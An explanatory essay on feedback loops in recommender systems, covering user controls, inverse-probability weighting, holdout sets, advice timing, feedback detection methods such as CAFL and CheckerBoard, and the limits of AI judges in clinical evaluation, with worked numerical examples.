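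Independent researchers don't appear to have published a test of whether Your Algorithm follows people's requests, or for how long. The copying method from the TikTok audit would suit such a test if it could be adapted to Instagram. Researchers could ask for less running content on two identical accounts, keep watching running videos on only one of them, and see whether that viewing overrode the request.

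There is more evidence on research prototypes. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets people make requests such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". During training, a language model judges whether someone who made a given request would approve of each item, and smaller models learn to approximate these judgments. The recommender then adds the predicted approval to its usual signals, such as predicted engagement, rather than replacing them. In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film site, the method increased people's satisfaction and sense of control. The study detected no drop in engagement, but with so few people it could easily have missed a moderate one.

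Users who can describe the feed they want in plain language still have to decide what to ask for. A person who asks for less politics may not have considered whether that includes news about a local school closure. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interview that helps people find such gaps. In an online study on the social network Bluesky, participants significantly preferred feeds built from these interviews to feeds built from their unaided descriptions. Another prototype, *PILOT* (2025), keeps users' requests in a visible record. Users can pause, edit or remove an entry or return to an earlier version, which makes it easier to correct a request that filters too much.

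People also have to find the controls. In Mozilla's experiment, participants with the extra button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, and those without it 37 times. The difference wasn't statistically significant because participants varied so much, but it became significant when Mozilla excluded anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, which lowered the rates to 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos. Instagram is now testing buttons beneath individual Reels that let users ask for more or less of the same, according to Net Influencer's *Instagram Tests New Ways to Surface ‘Your Algorithm’ Controls*.

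## Ways to keep corrections informative

Suppose a listener who likes jazz rejects a jazz album only because the cover is ugly. If the system then stops recommending jazz, the log will contain no evidence that the listener likes it. In a self-reinforcing correction like this one, an update based on user responses changes later recommendations so that later responses appear to confirm it, even if it was wrong. To catch such errors, a platform has to collect some data that its own recommendations didn't determine.

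### Some chance for every option

Suppose a system can show a new item to 500 fans of a genre and 500 other users. It shows the item to each fan with probability 0.9 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. Of those who see it, 80% of the fans and 20% of the others accept it.

| | Fans | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| See the item | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Accept it | 360 | 10 | 370 |
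| Acceptances divided by the probability of seeing it | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The raw acceptance rate is 370/500, or 74%. But if all 1,000 users saw the item, only 500 would accept it. Inverse-probability weighting recovers the correct 50% from the same log by dividing each response by the probability that the user would see the item:

estimate = (1/N) × sum over users who saw it of (response / probability of seeing it)

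Here N is the number of users, and a response is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. Each acceptance from the other users counts as ten because the system showed the item to only one in ten of them.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows that such weighted estimates are right on average if every user has some chance of responding to every item. The paper tests the method on a complete set of film ratings by revealing only about 5% of them, with low ratings under-represented. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some films that people would rate one star, and its average error was 0.102 stars. Another made the same number of mistakes, but on films that people would rate four stars, and its average error was 0.026. On the visible ratings alone, the first set seemed far better, with an error of 0.011 against 0.173 for the second.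 Weighting the visible ratings gave the correct error for both sets.

Weighting fails completely if other users have no chance of seeing the item. The data then show only that about 400 fans would accept it, so the true acceptance rate could be anything from 40% to 90%.

Estimates also become unreliable when some users have a very small chance of seeing the item. If the other users see it with probability 0.01, each of their acceptances counts as 100. More than a third of the time, none of them accepts it, and the estimate is about 40%. Two acceptances would bring it to about 60%. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that a few large weights can dominate an estimate in this way. A common remedy is to cap the weights, which is called clipping, but this biases the estimate. In the original example, a cap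 of 5 would give an estimate of 45% instead of 50%.

The platform also needs to know the probabilities. It can record them if it randomizes its recommendations, but researchers often have no record of what users saw. Without one, *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) notes, recommenders treat items people never saw as items they didn't want. According to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), researchers commonly estimate exposure from an item's popularity, and finding suitable probabilities remains a major challenge. In the example, a single figure for the item's popularity would not help, because half of all users saw the item and dividing every response by 0.5 gives 74% again.

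The drawback in the example is that 40 of the 50 other users who see the item reject it. Random exploration can also speed up drift, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' model. The conflict is greatest after an override, because the system can only find out whether someone has changed their mind about a topic by sometimes ignoring their request not to see it. An occasional jazz album is a small imposition, but with betting videos the platform should probably accept not knowing whether the user has changed their mind.

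### Choices made without advice

Weighting corrects for who saw a recommendation, but not for how it influenced their choices. In the A-or-B example, the system could recommend A to most users and B to a random tenth, and weight their choices perfectly. It would correctly estimate that recommending A to everyone leads 90% to choose A, even though only half of the users prefer A.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, describe each person by the decisions they would make under each possible recommendation and with none. If nobody reacts against a recommendation, which they also assume, the users in the A-or-B example look like this:

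| Share of users | Choice if the system recommends A | Choice if it recommends B | Choice with no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | A | A |
| 10% | B | B | B |
| 80% | A | B | Unknown |

Recommending A and B at random reveals everything except the bottom right cell. The earlier calculation gave the correct answer, one half, only because the blind followers had the same tastes as everyone else. If all the blind followers preferred B, the log would look the same, but only 10% of users would prefer A. To distinguish the two cases, the system has to give some users no recommendation.

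*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that whenever a hospital updates a risk score, it train the new model only on a random group of patients who were given no score and treated according to ordinary practice. One of the paper's examples is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. A new model trained on the results would underestimate these women's risk without treatment, and might stop flagging similar women. Training on patients who had a score but no treatment wouldn't solve this, since doctors may have left them untreated because their scores were low.

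The women in this holdout set lose the benefit of the score, but a set that is too small produces a poor model. Suppose each woman in the set loses 1 unit of benefit, and every other patient loses 100/n units through the errors of a model trained on a holdout of n. Among 10,000 patients, the total loss is 10,000 units with a holdout of 100, 1,900 with a holdout of 1,000, and 5,100 with a holdout of 5,000. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how risks change and how models improve with data, that the total loss from regular updates need grow only in proportion to N<sup>2/3</sup> for a population of N. A population eight times as large would then lose only four times as much.

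One argument for holding some patients out is that refusing to do so can be less ethical, because everyone then gets inaccurate scores. This argument is strong when the score would otherwise become dangerously wrong, although the patients held out bear a risk for the benefit of others. It also gives a reason not to settle for a performatively stable model. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score could settle at 30%, which leads to moderate treatment. The actual risk is then 30%, so the prediction is accurate even though the patient needed stronger treatment.

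Holdouts are harder to arrange in a video feed, because something has to play first. A chronological feed is one substitute, but in the experiment on X, the algorithm had already influenced which accounts people followed. A holdout removes the influence of the current recommendation, but the user may still be acting on tastes that earlier recommendations helped form.

### When to advise

Asking for a person's own judgment before showing advice has a similar purpose and still gives everyone help, but it has a similar weakness. In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants who never saw the algorithm's advice put a defendant's risk at zero in 10.5% of their estimates, while the algorithm never did. Participants who saw its advice after every estimate almost stopped giving zeros in their own first estimates, even though people's zeros were more accurate than their average estimate. With the trained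 policy, which showed advice about a third of the time, the share of zeros was 11.0%. A system that always asks first and then always advises may therefore collect imitations of its own estimates.

Advice can also make good judgments worse. Noti and Chen analyzed an earlier experiment in which people always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own. In 36% of cases the person had been more accurate than the algorithm, and in about a third of those cases their answer got worse after they saw the advice. Noti and Chen trained a policy to decide when to give advice, and it chose correctly 74% of the time. Perfect timing would have raised people's score from 0.781 to 0.825, so better timing could still help considerably. But the participants were online workers, and judges with years of experience may imitate an algorithm less.

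McLaughlin and Spiess tested different kinds of advice in a hiring game in which 1,083 people each made 25 decisions about hypothetical applicants. The participant knew the role an applicant wanted, the algorithm had access to the applicant's personality type, and whether the applicant was good depended on both.

| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The best decision based on personality type alone | 76.2% |
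| As above, but silent for two of the five personality types | 78.8% |
| The best decision for the roles in which applicants varied in quality | 81.6% |

Participants already knew that every engineering applicant was good, so the most successful algorithm gave advice suited to the other roles, without regard to engineers. It always gave advice, which shows that an algorithm doesn't have to withhold advice to complement what people know.

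For learning, however, the silence has to be random. Participants in the hiring game could see the algorithm's rule, so they could infer from its silence that the applicant had one of two personality types. The "about equal" message in Komiyama and Noda's navigation model likewise gives drivers information about the traffic. Choices made after such a signal can be very informative, but they aren't the choices people would make without the system. An algorithm that stays silent only when it predicts people will do well also collects no unaided decisions in the cases it predicts they will find hard.

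### Correcting for the system's own past choices

A system can misread even varied data, because earlier responses determined which later responses it collected. Krauth and colleagues propose causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), which uses inverse-probability weighting with probabilities that depend on what the system had inferred about the user just before each recommendation. The system can calculate these probabilities because it made the recommendations.

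The earlier viewer likes both drama and science fiction. Suppose that after the first round the system recommends a certain drama with probability 0.9 and a certain science fiction film with probability 0.1. If the viewer rates both, the science fiction rating gets a weight of 10 and the drama rating a weight of 1.1. Ordinary retraining would weight them equally, so ratings of the many dramas the system had shown would outweigh ratings of the occasional science fiction film.

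Many systems never recommend the same film to a user twice, so its probability falls to zero after the first showing. CAFL then uses the earlier rating as a substitute for the ones the system can no longer collect. Krauth and colleagues prove that the result is right on average under three assumptions:

- Recommending one item to one user doesn't affect ratings of other items or by other users at the same time.
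- A user would respond to an item in the same way whenever the system recommended it.
- The system has some chance of recommending each item to each user in at least one round.

The first assumption is doubtful for a ranked list, where items compete for attention. The second is plausible for a film but not for a song the user has just heard ten times. Krauth and colleagues say the method can be extended to tastes that change over time. But in their causal model, recommendations affect only which items users rate, not which items they like, so the method can't identify a preference shift.

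The evidence comes from simulations. In one, the average squared error of predicted ratings was 2.001 without a correction, 1.896 with an earlier method by Pan and colleagues, and 1.818 with CAFL, which is 9% lower than without a correction. But the simulation's conditions favored any weighting method. Each of the user's 100 top-ranked items was only ten times as likely to appear as each of the other 900, so almost half of all recommendations came from outside the top 100, which would be unacceptable in most real feeds.

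In two other simulations, a model that learned from randomly chosen items still beat CAFL in most cases. CAFL made users' recommendations less alike in one simulation. In the other, both CAFL and learning from random items made them more alike, so similar recommendations do not prove that there is a feedback loop.

### Detecting changes that the model causes

A platform may need to measure its influence before correcting for it or choosing a penalty to weaken feedback during retraining. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose adding small random amounts to a model's predictions and checking whether its later predictions follow them. Because the amounts are random, only feedback can connect them to the later predictions.

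Suppose a platform predicts watch time for a large set of videos, then raises the predictions for a random half by 0.1 minutes and lowers the rest by 0.1. If the next predictions for the two halves differ by 0.16 minutes on average, each extra predicted minute adds 0.8 minutes to the next prediction. In the calculation from two retraining steps, growing interest could be mistaken for feedback. Here, if interest in all the videos grows, the predictions for both halves rise together and the difference stays at 0.16.

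The test needs a lot of data when the added noise is small. For n videos, the standard error of the estimated feedback is

(natural variation in the next predictions) / (size of the added noise × √n)

where both quantities are standard deviations. With natural variation of 1 minute and noise of 0.1 minutes, 10,000 videos give a standard error of 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 takes a million. Larger noise would work faster, but as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out, it makes the predictions that people receive worse. Wager and colleagues tried the method on a live model in a search engine. In a ranked list, noise too small to change the order would have no effect, so the test could miss feedback that a larger change would trigger.

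*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes CheckerBoard, a method for testing whether a model's predictions change the kinds of cases it later receives. Ordinary monitoring can detect such a change but can't show whether the model caused it. CheckerBoard temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, then reverses the pattern. For example, a lender might approve applicants in one income band and reject those in the next, then swap the two. If applications from each band become more common while the lender approves them, its decisions are probably the cause.

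The researchers report false alarms in 0% to 20% of simulations and call this low, but it is high for a test meant to have a false alarm rate of about 1%. The method worked almost perfectly on two of three real datasets to which they had added feedback. It failed on the third, a set of credit card transactions of which only 0.172% belonged to the rarer class. The researchers know of no dataset with real feedback on which to test the method.

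CheckerBoard also becomes less effective once a model has settled into a stable state, because the data then stops changing, so a platform would have to run the test early. The test also requires the platform to make deliberately wrong predictions, which may be harmless for film suggestions but is hard to justify for loans.

### Evidence from outside the loop

A system can meet all these conditions and still pursue the wrong goal, so some evidence has to come from outside its training process. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI judges, models that grade another system's output against written criteria. In the paper's example, an AI tool writes up a doctor's appointment but leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, the note passes.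 A team that keeps whichever version of the tool scores highest may then make the omission more common while the scores improve.

Even a judge with the right criteria may fail to detect omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. High overall agreement can hide this failure. If clinicians mark 5 of 100 notes unsafe, a judge that passes all 100 still agrees with them on 95.

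Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing each new version with the old one on cases not used in its development. The assessors shouldn't know which version they are reading or how the judge rated it. Once the team uses the results to guide revisions, the cases are no longer independent, so a platform can't trust the score if it keeps improving a model against the same test. Clinicians should also review a random sample of the notes that the judge passed, since the judge can't refer problems it doesn't detect. These precautions are reasonable, but the team acknowledges that its specific requirements are untested proposals.

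One recommendation is to record where each training label came from, which is especially useful for overrides. Suppose an AI tool suggests the wrong diagnosis in 20 of 100 cases, and doctors who see the suggestions correct only half of these. If the hospital treats the doctors' final diagnoses as the truth, the tool appears to be right 90 times, and the next model learns from the ten errors the doctors left uncorrected. A record of whether each doctor decided before seeing the suggestion would let developers separate independent diagnoses from those the tool may have influenced. For a video feed, the equivalent record would include what the system showed, where it appeared and how likely the system was to show it.

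Later outcomes provide a separate check, but the system may have influenced them too, as it did for the women who took aspirin because of a high pre-eclampsia score. A platform could also ask people a week later whether an evening's viewing had been worth the time, which should reveal some videos they clicked on and regretted. But people who have left the platform may never answer, and those whose tastes have changed will judge by their new tastes. If the platform trains on the answers, the survey becomes part of the feedback loop, and the platform needs other evidence to check it.

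None of these methods determines which preferences ought to count. That problem remained in the example of Bob, even though the system had complete information about his preferences. A feed might give one viewer a lasting interest in cooking and another a lasting interest in betting. Both viewers may accept videos on their topic when the system shows them at random, search for the topic when they get no recommendations, and say in a survey that they are satisfied. Many people would still want the system to keep serving the first interest but not the second, especially if the second viewer had once asked it not to show betting.

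Abou Mrad and colleagues draw a similar distinction in medicine. Whether a note includes the emergency instruction has a right answer, so disagreement means someone made a mistake. But clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and the researchers recommend keeping that disagreement in the record instead of forcing a single answer. They also point out that calibrating a judge can't supply a criterion missing from its instructions. For the second viewer, the platform would have to record the earlier request and decide how much weight to give it, because later viewing data can't determine that weight.
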